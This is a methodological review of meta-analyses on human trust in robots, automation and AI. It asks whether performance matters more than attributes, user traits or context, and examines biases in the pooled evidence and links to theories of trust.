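Many researchers regard performance as the main driver of trust in AI, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research. The 2011 analysis reached the same conclusion about robots. Checking this conclusion first requires putting the pooled results on one scale.

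The table gives effect sizes as correlations with trust. Those for group comparisons were converted from d or g using the formula given earlier, and the intervals for robots are the recalculated ones.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Human | Performance | Attributes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, 2011 | correlations | .09 (−.19 to .37), k = 7 | .34 (−.23 to .91), k = 5 | .03 (−.22 to .28), k = 5 | .11 (−.22 to .44), k = 4 |
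| | group comparisons | −.01, k = 2 | .33, k = 2 | .23 (.06 to .38), k = 8 | .23 (.04 to .40), k = 5 |
| Schaefer and colleagues, automation, 2016 | correlations, 16 studies in all | .16 | .41, with attributes | see performance | too few |
| | group comparisons, 30 studies in all | .24 | .26, with attributes | see performance | too few |
| Yu, AI, 2025 | both | attitude to technology .65 (.37 to .93), k = 8; experience with AI .20 (.09 to .31), k = 24; gender .04 (−.01 to .10), k = 17 | .24 (.18 to .30), k = 68 | human likeness .32 (.22 to .42), k = 27; transparency .26 (.21 to .31), k = 66 | social influence .57 (.49 to .65), k = 9; risk of the task .03 (−.07 to .13), k = 18 |
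| Atf and Lewis, explanations, 2025 | both | | | .20 (.17 to .22), k = 90 | |
| Xu and colleagues, human-like features, 2023 | both | | | .14, 44 effects | |

Yu corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which makes little difference for performance (.23 before, .24 after) but more for social influence (.50 before, .57 after).

### Which rankings recur

No single ranking of factors holds across all the results. The most consistent pattern is that trust correlates more strongly with characteristics of the machine than with those of the user, at .24 versus .09 for robots (with the machine's performance and attributes combined) and .41 versus .16 for automation. But the same research group produced both analyses, probably using some of the same studies, and the difference almost disappears in the automation studies that compared groups.

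Performance ranks above attributes only for robots, where the estimates for performance rest on five correlational studies and two experiments. The second-hand averages for *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2020 update, have the same order but are doubtful. In Yu's much larger collection of AI studies, performance ranks last of the five features of the AI, behind the quality of the information the AI produces (.37, k = 23), human likeness (.32), the quality of the interaction (.31, k = 11) and transparency (.26). This order is also uncertain, because human likeness leads performance by .08 with a margin of error of about .11.

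User characteristics differ too much in how strongly they correlate with trust to rank as a group. Yu's estimates run from .65 for a favourable attitude to technology to −.05 for conscientiousness, so an average for "human factors" mostly reflects which traits researchers chose to study. Contextual factors also vary widely. Social influence, a person's sense that people important to them think they should use the AI, has one of the largest correlations with trust in Yu's thesis, while the complexity and risk of the task have almost none.

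Several of the most striking figures come from only a few studies. The figure for attitude to technology is based on eight studies and the one for social influence on nine, and both factors are opinions that people usually give on the same questionnaire as their trust. Similarity between the person and the AI has an average of .46 from four studies, but the interval runs from −.32 to 1.25, so the true relationship could be negative, absent or strongly positive.

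Where performance ranks also depends on what counts as performance. Yu separately pooled people's belief that an AI is able to do its job, which correlates .70 with trust (.61 to .79, k = 8), more than any other factor in the thesis. Someone who classed this belief as performance could report that performance matters most. Yu classes it as a judgement of trustworthiness, which leaves performance last among the AI's features. Either choice is reasonable, but a high correlation is to be expected because believing that a machine is able is so close to trusting it.

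### How strongly the experimenter varied each factor

Even flawless experiments might not show which factors matter most, because an effect size depends on how much the experimenter changed the factor. In a hypothetical example, each percentage point of reliability adds 0.02 standard deviations of trust. One laboratory compares a machine that is right 60 percent of the time with one that is right 90 percent, and finds d = 0.6. Another compares 80 percent with 90 percent and finds d = 0.2. If an experiment on a friendly voice finds d = 0.4, the voice ranks below reliability by the first laboratory's result and above it by the second's.

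A reviewer who compares the effect of a friendly voice with the difference in trust between machines that are 60 and 90 percent reliable will conclude that reliability matters more than friendliness. If the machines are instead 80 and 90 percent reliable, the reviewer will conclude that friendliness matters more, even though each point of reliability adds the same amount of trust in both laboratories. A ranking of the factors that affect trust therefore depends partly on how much each study varied them.

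Surveys have a similar problem. If everyone surveyed uses a machine that is right between 80 and 90 percent of the time, reliability can explain little of the variation in their trust, however much they care about it. The correlation between reliability and trust will be larger if some people's machines are right only 60 percent of the time.

In Ross's dissertation, the automated aids were right 75 or 95 percent of the time, and the average effect on trust was 0.71, or about 0.036 for each percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent would add only about 0.18, a quarter of what a designer might expect from the average effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every percentage point counts equally, which may be untrue, and because the comparisons behind the average varied widely.

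Analysts could adjust experiments on reliability to a common strength by recording the two accuracy levels in each one and estimating the gain in trust per percentage point of accuracy. They can't do this for friendliness or human likeness, which have no natural unit. Yu tested four moderators (the form the AI takes, the measure of trust, the study's design and its setting), but not the strength of the manipulation.

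Which factor matters most therefore depends on how much each factor varies. If machines ranged from useless to perfect, performance would very probably matter most. Few people would keep trusting a navigation system that never found the destination, even if it had a pleasant voice. But a company whose product is already right 95 percent of the time may be choosing between a better voice and two more percentage points of accuracy. At Ross's rate, those two points would raise trust by about 0.07.

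### Does performance come first?

Good evidence suggests that performance matters a great deal. Its average association with trust is positive in both kinds of evidence on robots and in the much larger body of evidence on AI. Reliability was also a significant predictor of trust in the 2021 analysis of AI. Individual experiments, including those Patton reviewed, also support this. Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy.

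Research on whether people prefer AI or a human gives some support to the stronger claim that performance matters most. *Descriptive Statistics*, the output behind Zehnle and colleagues' analysis of resistance to AI, lets readers compare several features within one set of 440 effects. Each figure below is the difference in d between the two versions of AI named, and a positive number means people responded more favourably to the first.

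| Comparison | Difference in d | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Performs better than people, or worse | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Limited autonomy, or extensive | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Human-like, or not | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Recognises what is unique about the person, or doesn't | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Explains itself, or doesn't | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Performance has the largest difference, as capability did in Li and colleagues' analysis of acceptance. But its lead over autonomy is 0.19, with a margin of error of about 0.33, so the order could be due to chance. Only 63 of the 440 effects concern an AI that participants knew to be better or worse than people, and 275 are not classified by performance. The contrast between an AI that is better than people and one that is worse may also be much stronger than the contrasts used in most experiments on accuracy.

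Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred a human (d = −0.50). The difference of 0.77 is large, but it doesn't show how much is due to capability, because the preference for AI required both conditions.

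The best evidence against the strong claim comes from the experiments on trust in Yu's data. When Yu split the studies by design, transparency had an average correlation of .25 in 61 experimental studies (.20 to .30), while performance had an average of .15 in 29 (.09 to .20). Transparency's correlation is higher by .10, with a margin of error of about .07 if the two averages are independent, whereas the strong claim implies that performance's should be higher.

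I would expect the strength of the manipulations to explain part of this.

Researchers can compare a machine that gives an explanation with one that gives none, but when they vary accuracy, the less accurate machine is often still fairly good. In Ross's experiment, it was 75 percent accurate. An r of .25 corresponds to a d of about 0.52, which is the effect that 15 percentage points of accuracy would have at the rate in Ross's experiment. Raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent would therefore have a larger effect than this, while raising it from 85 to 95 percent would have a smaller one.

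The low figure for performance is also less certain than its interval suggests. Yu's averages are .36 for correlational studies and .15 for experiments. A difference that large should give an F of about 12, but the meta-regression gives 0.27, which is far from significant. This is possibly because the averages weight studies by their number of participants, so a few large experiments with weak effects could have pulled the .15 down. If so, transparency's lead over performance would shrink.

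Experiments that vary several factors at once avoid some of these problems, because the participants, task and questionnaire are the same for every factor. Their results conflict, though. In Ross's dissertation, accuracy had a far larger effect than the type of adviser. But *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which human likeness was one of the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. The results of such experiments still depend on how far the researchers varied each factor.

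High performance is also not always enough to earn trust. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers on the battlefield. People strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they consider them less moral than soldiers, and more accuracy would do little to address that objection.

The evidence supports the claim that performance matters for trust, but not that it matters most. Performance may well matter most when it varies widely enough, but nobody has shown that this holds over the ranges designers usually face.

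### Robots, automation and AI

The published averages don't clearly show whether people trust robots differently from other automation. The machine's own features correlate with trust more strongly for automation (.41) than for robots (.24), but in group comparisons their effect is larger for robots (d = 0.67) than for automation (g = 0.53).

Neither gap is convincing, because each is smaller than its margin of error. The gap in correlations is .17, with a margin of about .37, and the gap in group comparisons is 0.14, with a margin of about 0.32. These margins are correct only if the effects for automation vary between studies as much as the 2011 effects did, and if every study contributed to the average for the machine. They are also calculated as if the two analyses were independent, although the automation analysis expanded the one on robots.

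AI seems to differ more, since its performance correlates with trust at .24, compared with .34 for robots. But Yu's .24 mixes surveys with experiments. The correlational studies alone give .36, almost the same as the figure for robots. In experiments, the figure for AI is .15, well below the .33 for robots, but the robot figure comes from only two studies.

Comparing separate meta-analyses can't isolate the effect of machine type, because the studies they cover also differ in date, trust measure, tasks and participants. The papers that Hancock and colleagues found appeared between 1996 and 2010, while Yu's run to April 2023. Nearly all the robot studies measured trust by questionnaire after one interaction, while 13 of Yu's results on performance concern behaviour.

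Such differences could matter, judging by Yu's own subgroups. Performance has a correlation of .40 with trust in seven offline studies (.20 to .60) and .21 in 51 online ones (.14 to .28). The correlation is .28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and .14 when they measured behaviour. Neither difference is significant in the meta-regressions, but both are larger than the gap of .10 between robots and AI.

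Suppose performance has a correlation of .40 with trust in every laboratory study and .20 in every online study, whatever the type of machine. If 80 percent of robot studies take place in laboratories and the rest online, their average correlation will be .36. If 10 percent of AI studies take place in laboratories and the rest online, their average will be .22. The gap of .14 between robots and AI would come entirely from where the studies took place, not from the type of machine.

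Subgroups within a single meta-analysis allow a better comparison, because the same analyst chose and coded all the studies. Yu divided AI into robots, virtual agents such as chatbots and avatars, and embedded AI, meaning programs with no visible form or identity. Yu's table lists only the factors for which the groups differed meaningfully.

| Factor | Robots | Virtual agents | Embedded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
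| Favourable attitude to AI | .77 (.30 to 1.23), k = 3 | .28 (.06 to .50), k = 8 | .12 (.01 to .24), k = 8 |
| Experience with AI | no studies | .39 (.09 to .70), k = 6 | .09 (−.01 to .19), k = 17 |
| Age | no studies | .15 (−.17 to .47), k = 3 | −.06 (−.11 to −.01), k = 15 |

All three factors concern the user. Yu found no clear sign that performance, transparency or human likeness matters more for one form of AI than another. Glikson and Woolley had suggested in an earlier review that low reliability might damage trust in embedded AI more than trust in robots. Yu's result doesn't support that suggestion, but it isn't strong evidence against it because some of the groups may have been small.

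The differences that did appear are uncertain. The figure of .77 for robots comes from 213 people, and its interval extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. The result for experience may reflect study method instead of machine type. In Yu's tables, experience with AI correlates .39 with trust for virtual agents and .09 for embedded AI, but it also correlates .47 in the five correlational studies and .09 in the 19 experimental ones. These splits are so similar that they may largely divide the studies into the same two groups. If most studies of virtual agents were surveys, these figures could not separate the effect of the machine from that of the method.

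Of all the attributes, human likeness has evidence from the widest range of machines. Its effect may depend on the type of machine, but the support for this comes mainly from Xu and colleagues' result for physically present robots, which still needs confirming.

The two large analyses of preferences between AI and people disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger resistance to robots than to algorithms, whereas Qin and colleagues, whose analysis included almost the same number of effects, found that appreciation of AI was stronger for robots. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 effects for robots, so a few unpopular robots, or a few jobs people prefer humans to do, could have produced their result. Until someone reconciles the two findings, neither is a good basis for predicting how people will respond to a new robot.

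### Changing the machine and keeping the task

A direct experiment, which randomly assigns people different machines for the same task, can test whether people trust a robot more than, say, a program on a screen. It can also test whether a factor such as reliability affects trust in the robot more than trust in the program. These questions are separate because people could trust robots less in general and still respond to their errors exactly as they respond to a program's.

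Most of the direct evidence concerns the first question. In two studies in the 2011 analysis, people trusted a robot in the room more than a robot on a television screen, with effects of about one standard deviation or more. That is a large difference for a change that need not affect how well the robot works. But these studies compared two ways of presenting a robot, so they don't show how people would respond to other machines.

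*Evolving Trust in Robots* cites two experiments that come closer. One from 2007 compared a humanoid robot with a computer agent. One from 2015 found that people responded better to robots than to computer tablets when the machines gave healthcare instructions. A better response can include enjoyment or cooperation as well as trust. Robots and tablets also differ in several ways, including size, movement and novelty, so the result can't show which difference people responded to.

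Researchers can avoid this by changing only what people believe about the machine. Ross presented the advice as coming from either robots or students, and the label barely affected trust. A label alone may therefore matter little when people can see how accurate the advice is, but Ross compared a machine with a person rather than two types of machine.

Many more studies compare machines with people than compare one type of machine with another. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which a person dealt with either a human or an artificial partner, such as a chatbot, virtual human or robot. They included only studies where the two partners performed the task equally well. They found no significant difference in how much people trusted the two, whether researchers measured trust by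 behaviour or by questionnaire.

A second analysis used Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence that no difference exists. It found strong evidence that people's behaviour shows no difference in trust between machines and humans, but it was inconclusive for questionnaires. The questionnaire results also varied a good deal between studies, so an average near zero could hide some machines that people trust more than a human and others that they trust less.

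Zhou and colleagues also found that people judged the artificial partners less competent than the human ones, although their performance was the same. Reliability and the type of machine may therefore not be fully separate factors, because if a robot and a program have identical error rates, users may still think one is more reliable than the other.

The chatbot experiment in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* is the most relevant evidence on whether the type of machine changes which factors matter. Warmth mattered more than competence for a human-like chatbot but less for a machine-like one. Because the ranking reversed within a single type of machine, "chatbot" may be too broad a category to have one ranking, and the same could be true of "robot" or "AI".

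Experiments on this question need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a simple effect of d = 0.2, a researcher needs about 790 participants in two equal groups. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect of reliability is 0.2 larger for a robot than for a program, the researcher needs about 3,100, because they have to estimate two effects, each from half of the participants, and compare them. A study of 100 people that found no such difference would be very weak evidence that none exists.

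## Weaknesses the meta-analyses share

Some of the faults described so far, such as a misprint or a lost minus sign, are confined to a single paper. Others appear in most of the literature, and readers who know about them can often tell whether a pooled estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

### Several results from the same people

The meta-analyses contain many more effects than studies, because researchers often report several effects from one experiment, for instance when each participant rates three robots or fills in two trust scales. These effects are not independent evidence, since anything odd about the sample or the task can shift them all in the same direction.

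| Meta-analysis | Effects | Sources | Effects per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 2011, correlations | 69 | 10 papers | 6.9 |
| Robots, 2011, comparisons | 47 | 11 papers | 4.3 |
| Automation, 2016, comparisons | 164 | 30 studies | 5.5 |
| Automation, 2016, correlations | 63 | 16 studies | 3.9 |
| Trust in AI, 2025 (Yu) | 592 | 120 studies | 4.9 |
| Acceptance of AI, 2025 (Li and colleagues) | 287 | 136 studies | 2.1 |

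An invented example shows what happens if an analyst ignores this. Ten studies supply seven effects each, and the 70 effects have an average d of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.6/√70, or 0.072, and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.44. But if effects from the same study correlate .5 with one another, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

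1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.

The standard error doubles to 0.143, and the interval widens to 0.02–0.58. The 70 effects contain about as much information as 17 or 18 independent ones. With a correlation of .6 instead of .5, the interval would just include zero.

Statistical dependence among results doesn't by itself push the average up or down, but it can give too much weight to the papers that report the most results. Ross's dissertation supplied 26 of the 69 correlations in the 2011 analysis. Hancock and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the effects within each paper first. Their intervals are still too narrow, but because they leave out differences between studies. Patton's average correlation between trust and dependence does seem to count some participants several times.

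### Results that never reach the average

The best evidence of missing results in this literature comes from published papers. Yu dropped 67 articles because they lacked a sample size or any statistic that could be converted to a correlation, and kept 104. That excluded about 39 percent of the articles that had passed the other tests. Authors tend to give full figures for significant results and to write only "not significant" for the rest, so the average of the reported correlations is too high. If the 104 articles averaged .24 and the 67 would have averaged .10, the average for all 171 would be about .19.

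That calculation is hypothetical, but counting nine such results as zero lowered the average from .17 to .14 in Xu and colleagues' analysis of human-like features.

Researchers can also choose what to report after seeing the data, which is easier if they never said what they expected. For example, a team that tries three unrelated measures of trust has a 14 percent chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect, and a meta-analyst may see only that result. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) mapped 1,156 empirical articles and closely read the most cited ones in each discipline. Benk (2024), summarizing the project in *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reports that most of the articles read closely developed no theoretical model or hypothesis about trust. Benk calls this exploratory approach less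 rigorous and less reproducible than other methods, and argues for more comprehensive studies that can support theories of trust. In the meantime, Benk suggests that researchers say openly when they are exploring.

Hancock and colleagues reported no test for publication bias in 2011, though a test on at most 11 studies would have had little chance of detecting it. Yu concluded from four checks that bias was unlikely, but those checks are weaker evidence than they seem.

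- A funnel plot of all the studies looked symmetrical. The plot combines factors as different as age and perceived ability, whose true correlations with trust differ greatly, so it is hard to know what shape to expect.
- Egger's test, which measures asymmetry in the plot, gave z = −.17 and p = .086. These don't match. A z of −.17 has a p of about .86, which is no sign of asymmetry, while a p of .086 requires a z of about 1.7 in either direction, which is a weak one. Somebody probably misplaced a decimal point.
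- The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many results are missing from one side of the plot, gave zero. Its standard error was 12.89, so the estimate is roughly compatible with 25 missing results.
- The fail-safe N is the number of unpublished null results that would make the overall result non-significant. Yu's is 1,374,366.

That last figure is so large partly because the fail-safe N grows with roughly the square of the number of effects and treats them all as independent. If Yu's calculation used all 592 effects, counting each of the 120 studies only once would reduce the figure to about 56,000, assuming evidence of the same average strength. The average effect could also be inflated despite a large fail-safe N, which concerns only whether the average is zero, and hardly anyone thinks it is.

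Yu also ran the tests separately for each factor, which is more useful. But Yu cites the overall results as a reason not to search for unpublished studies, though searching would have been the more direct check. Hancock and colleagues did search a database of dissertations. On the whole, there is good evidence that results go missing because authors report them badly, but little evidence either way on whether journals reject null results about trust.

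### Two ratings from one person

When the same person rates a machine's performance and their trust in it, anything that affects both answers adds to the correlation. Suppose that a general liking for the machine accounts for a quarter of the variation in each rating, and that the remaining parts correlate only .15. The observed correlation will be

.25 + .75 × .15 = .36.

These match Yu's averages for AI performance, .15 in experiments and .36 in correlational studies. Shared liking could therefore explain the whole gap, but so could other differences between the two designs, such as whether they look at how well a machine works or how well people think it works.

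The gap between correlational studies and experiments also appears for factors other than performance. In Yu's data, the quality of the interaction with an AI correlates .42 with trust in correlational studies (.08 to .77) and .09 in experiments (−.08 to .26). For transparency, the figures are .47 (.12 to .81) and .25 (.20 to .30).

Correcting for unreliable questionnaires makes the problem slightly worse. The correction assumes that errors in the two ratings are unrelated, so it enlarges the part of the correlation due to shared liking along with the rest. It also raises correlations from surveys slightly more than those from experiments. Yu reasonably treated any factor that an experimenter had manipulated as perfectly reliable, so an observed correlation of .30 becomes .34 in a survey with two scales of reliability .88, but only .32 in an experiment with one such scale.

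Hancock and colleagues and the 2016 team both kept correlations and experiments apart, and Yu tested study design as a moderator. Atf and Lewis gave no separate averages in their analysis of explanations. Separate averages are only an indirect check for bias, because some correlational studies relate trust to facts people can report without bias, such as their age. A direct check would compare correlations between two ratings from the same person with correlations between one rating and an outside record, such as a log of the machine's errors.

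### One short encounter

In the 2011 data, researchers almost always measured trust "one time after a specific interaction", as Hancock and colleagues put it. This probably makes reliability look less important than it is, because people need time to find out how reliable a machine is.

If one machine is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, a user of the better machine has a 38 percent chance of seeing at least as many errors over ten decisions as a user of the worse one. Over 100 decisions, the chance falls to about 3 percent. An experiment that stops after ten decisions therefore leaves many participants with no evidence that the better machine is more reliable.

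People notice a face or a friendly voice at once, however, and its effect may fade as the novelty wears off. Brief experiments may therefore overstate the effect of attributes relative to performance. They could also exaggerate the effect of reliability if an early failure shocks people who would later have got used to failures, as participants did in Lee and Moray's experiment with continual faults.

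Reviewers have been asking for longer studies for years. Benk and colleagues describe a 2021 review of 83 articles on decisions made with AI advice that recommended studying trust over long periods and in real use. Yu suggests that different factors may matter at different stages of a relationship with an AI, but pooled too few long-term studies to test this. The 2021 meta-analysis of AI included how long a person and an AI had worked together among its contextual factors, but comparing newer teams with longer-standing ones doesn't show how trust changes within a team.

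### Who takes part

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. These papers contained 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 40 | 61 |
| Average number of participants | 232 | 72 |
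| Range | 9 to 1,224 | 8 to 865 |
| Recruitment | paid online panels in all but one | students in 29, experts in 8, staff in 3, often not stated |

Benk and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of the 1,156 articles they analyzed came from rich Western countries, and more than half from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They identified each article's country by the corresponding author's address, so these figures describe researchers better than participants. The articles Yu analyzed were all in English but included samples from China, Japan and South Korea.

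Students resemble one another in age and education, which shrinks correlations between these traits and trust. If age correlates .30 with trust among all adults, the correlation will be about .16 in a sample whose ages vary half as much. This may be one reason human factors look weak in the correlational studies. Similar participants can also raise d, because d is a difference between means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A gain of half a point on a trust scale is a d of 0.42 if the standard deviation is 1.2, but 0.50 if it is 1.0.

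An average that combines soldiers and pilots with students and online panels will depend on how many of each the analyst happened to find. Soldiers and pilots have training that most people lack, and they may have to use a machine whatever they think of it, which would weaken the link between trust and use.

Yu found that the risk of the task correlated .59 with trust in offline studies (.24 to .93) but only .02 in online studies (−.09 to .13). An analyst who had only the online studies would conclude that risk doesn't matter. The .59 is uncertain, since the average over all 18 studies is .03 and so few of them can have been offline. But the difference would make sense if risk means little to someone answering questions at home with nothing to lose.

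### Unlike things in one average

Averaging across a broad category can hide effects that run in opposite directions, because they cancel out and pull the average towards zero. Aquilino and colleagues list one study in which older adults had a much higher opinion of AI tools for detecting fake reviews than younger adults did, and another in which younger people trusted AI more. Yu's average correlation between age and trust is −.01, which could mean that age never makes a difference or that it has opposite effects in different cases.

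An average can also be too high because a category includes something very close to trust itself. For example, Yu's "performance" category includes people's expectation that the AI will help them do better.

Measures of trust vary as much as the antecedents do. In the most cited article in Benk and colleagues' collection, which introduced the explanation method LIME, researchers asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several models they chose. In the second most cited, on self-driving cars, the researchers adapted questions from studies of online shopping.

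Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found that software engineers rarely define trust, and that some equate it with accepting the code an assistant writes. Yet many programmers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy. Baltes and colleagues argue that without a common definition "true secondary research on trust is impossible", which would rule out meta-analysis. An analyst can still pool studies that used the same measure, so the claim is too strong, but it is a fair objection to averaging results from studies that define trust differently.

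Dividing factors into narrower categories leaves many categories with hardly any studies. Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to divide human or environmental factors any further. Fourteen years later, Yu still had fewer than three studies for each contextual factor except social influence, so there is no usable estimate for leadership, regulation or the culture of an organisation. Readers can easily mistake a missing estimate for evidence that a factor is unimportant.

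Another weakness is that some estimates come from only a handful of studies. One of Yu's subgroups has an average correlation of .07 with an interval from −2.10 to 2.24, which is wider than the whole range of possible correlations. The correlation of −.38 between trust in an AI and how well people do their task is more misleading, because its interval of −.50 to −.26 looks precise even though the estimate comes from two articles. In one, people who trusted the AI more when planning meals also relied more on its wrong predictions, and in the other, people who trusted it more made more wrong classifications. Trusting an AI that gives poor advice will hurt performance, but the sign could reverse with a better AI, and Yu advises caution for this reason.

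### The same studies again

The 2016 analysis of automation expanded the 2011 analysis of robots, the 2020 update covered robots again, and the 2021 analysis of AI included robots as one of its four types. The research teams also shared members. This overlap doesn't bias any single estimate, but it makes agreement between the analyses less informative than it appears.

The more studies the 2011 and 2016 meta-analyses share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence, because an unlucky sample or a coding mistake in the first can carry over into the second. If all 11 papers behind the 2011 comparisons were among the 30 studies in the 2016 comparisons, and every study had equal weight, the chance errors in the two averages would correlate at √(11/30), or .61. For the correlational studies, the figure would be √(10/16), or .79. These are upper limits, since the 2016 analysis seems to have dropped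 or combined some of the old effects.

The same applies to the large analyses of whether people prefer AI or humans, which probably drew on many of the same experiments. The 2021 meta-analysis had a rule against counting the same data twice, but such a rule can't prevent overlap between separate meta-analyses.

Frequent citation also makes the findings seem repeatedly confirmed. Benk and colleagues found that 190 of their 1,156 articles, or 16.4 percent, cite the 2011 meta-analysis, more than cite any other work except Lee and See's review. A reader who sees the meta-analysis's conclusion in dozens of introductions may not realise that they all rely on the same set of about 16 datasets.

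### What the early analyses achieved

Many of these weaknesses come from the original experiments. Hancock and colleagues could not pool studies of false alarms because nobody had run any, and they could not follow trust over months because researchers had measured it only once. They acknowledged these limits and listed the missing topics, including training, workload, self-confidence and task complexity. Researchers later filled some of the gaps, and human factors that had looked negligible in 2011 were significant in the 2020 update.

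Pooling also made the evidence easier to criticise. Before 2011, reviewers described the research on trust in robots in words, so a reader who doubted their conclusions had no figures to recalculate. Readers can question the 2011 figures only because the team published them in such detail.

This defence is stronger for the gaps in the evidence than for the statistics. Methods for including differences between studies in an interval were available in 2011, and a warning in the discussion section is little help to readers who take a single number from the abstract. Later analysts have less excuse because they had more studies and better software.

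### A stronger meta-analysis

Analysts could start by preregistering their plan, or publishing it before they collect any results. The plan would state which factors count as performance, which direction counts as positive for a factor such as culture, and how to treat a result reported only as "not significant". These choices can change a ranking, as the position of performance in Yu's data shows. If analysts make them after collecting the results, readers can't be sure the results didn't influence the choices.

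A multilevel model would handle several effects from one study by separating three kinds of variation: sampling error, differences between effects within a study, and differences between studies. A study with 26 effects would then count for somewhat more than a study with one, but far less than 26 times as much. When several effects come from the same people, their sampling errors are also correlated, so the analyst has to estimate that correlation or use standard errors that allow for it.

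Every average should come with a prediction interval. Yu comes close by reporting 80 percent credibility intervals, which describe how much the true correlation varies between settings. For AI performance the interval is −.09 to .56. A 95 percent interval calculated from the same spread runs from about −.25 to .73, so a designer could expect anything from a moderate negative relation to a very strong positive one.

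Analysts should also record how strongly each experimenter varied a factor, for instance by listing the two levels of accuracy compared. Noting how many decisions participants made and how many errors they saw before rating their trust would help too, because a ten-point difference in accuracy means little to someone who has seen no errors.

Li and colleagues placed their data in a public repository, so others can fix a coding error or try a different grouping without starting again. Raw data from the original experiments would be even more useful. Yu found that some questionnaires mix beliefs about an AI with intentions to use it, and analysts cannot separate the two using only a published total score. Raw data would also let analysts include some results they now discard because the standard deviation is missing.

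Finally, attitudes and behaviour need separate analyses. Benk suggests that behavioural measures may give more robust results, but people also follow a machine's advice because they are busy or unsure of themselves, so behaviour can't simply replace questionnaires as a measure of trust. Yu found a correlation of .26 between the two, with an interval of .04 to .48, and the same factor can relate to them differently. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI than younger people (−.06) but showed more of it in their behaviour (.13). Whether an AI or a person performed the task correlated .07 with attitudes and .47 with behaviour. Yu's tests did not find a significant effect of the type of measure, so these differences need confirming. If they are real, the combined average of .28 for who performs the task doesn't accurately describe either attitudes or behaviour.

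## What the pooled results say about theories of trust

Three theories have shaped much of the research on trust in machines. All three predict that people trust a machine more when it does its job well, and the pooled results support this. But the results give little reason to prefer one theory to another, partly because each also includes claims that an average effect can't test.

### What each theory predicts

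In Lee and See's theory, people base their trust in a machine on its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). Favourable information about any of the three should raise trust, and trust based on several of them should survive a failure better than trust based on one.

Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with a machine. As Pak and colleagues describe the theory, internal factors such as age and culture affect dispositional trust, and external factors such as the type of task affect situational trust. A meta-analysis should therefore find that traits, tasks and experience all correlate with trust.

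In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) theory of trust between people in organisations, one person's trust in another depends on the other's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the first person's general propensity to trust. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity means keeping to principles that person accepts. An employee may not confide mistakes to a mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee. Propensity should matter most before the employee knows anything about the mentor.

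The theories overlap a good deal. Lee and See match ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose, so the same finding often supports both.

### Performance and process

Performance has the best support, in both single experiments and the pooled results. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators of a simulated plant based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

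The pooled evidence on process comes mostly from studies of transparency and explanations, where the average effect on trust is also positive. This is a weaker test of Lee and See's theory than it seems, because they predict that people will trust a machine if they can understand its method *and* the method seems able to achieve their goals. An explanation that reveals a poor method should lower trust, as happened when a medical system highlighted the wrong parts of an image. The positive average may therefore mean only that most of the explanations made the systems look sensible.

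### Purpose, benevolence and integrity

The meta-analyses of machines offer little experimental evidence on purpose, benevolence or integrity. An experimenter can easily make a machine less accurate, but how to make one less benevolent is less obvious. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, though it reflects those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to machines that speak. Researchers could vary what participants believe about the designers' aims, but few have done so.

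In Razin and Feigh's analysis of surveys, people's general trust in a machine was related to their beliefs that it is capable, that it will follow laws and norms (similar to integrity) and that it will support their goals (similar to benevolence). Each belief was still related to trust after controlling for the other ratings. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that all three beliefs matter, although the same people rated both their beliefs and their trust.

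*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) tested trust between people more fully, pooling 132 samples of adults, mostly at work. For each factor, the last column of the table shows how much trust differs, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on that factor but equal on the other three.

| Factor | Samples | Corrected correlation with trust | Separate contribution |
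|---|---|---|---|
| Other person's ability | 18 | .67 | .39 |
| Other person's benevolence | 20 | .63 | .26 |
| Other person's integrity | 35 | .62 | .15 |
| Own propensity to trust | 10 | .27 | .12 |

Beliefs about a person's ability, honesty and kindness have nearly equal correlations with trust, but their separate contributions differ. People who think someone able also tend to think them honest and kind, so each correlation partly reflects the other two beliefs. Yu's correlation of .70 between an AI's perceived ability and trust is close to the .67 for people, and could overstate the separate role of ability in the same way.

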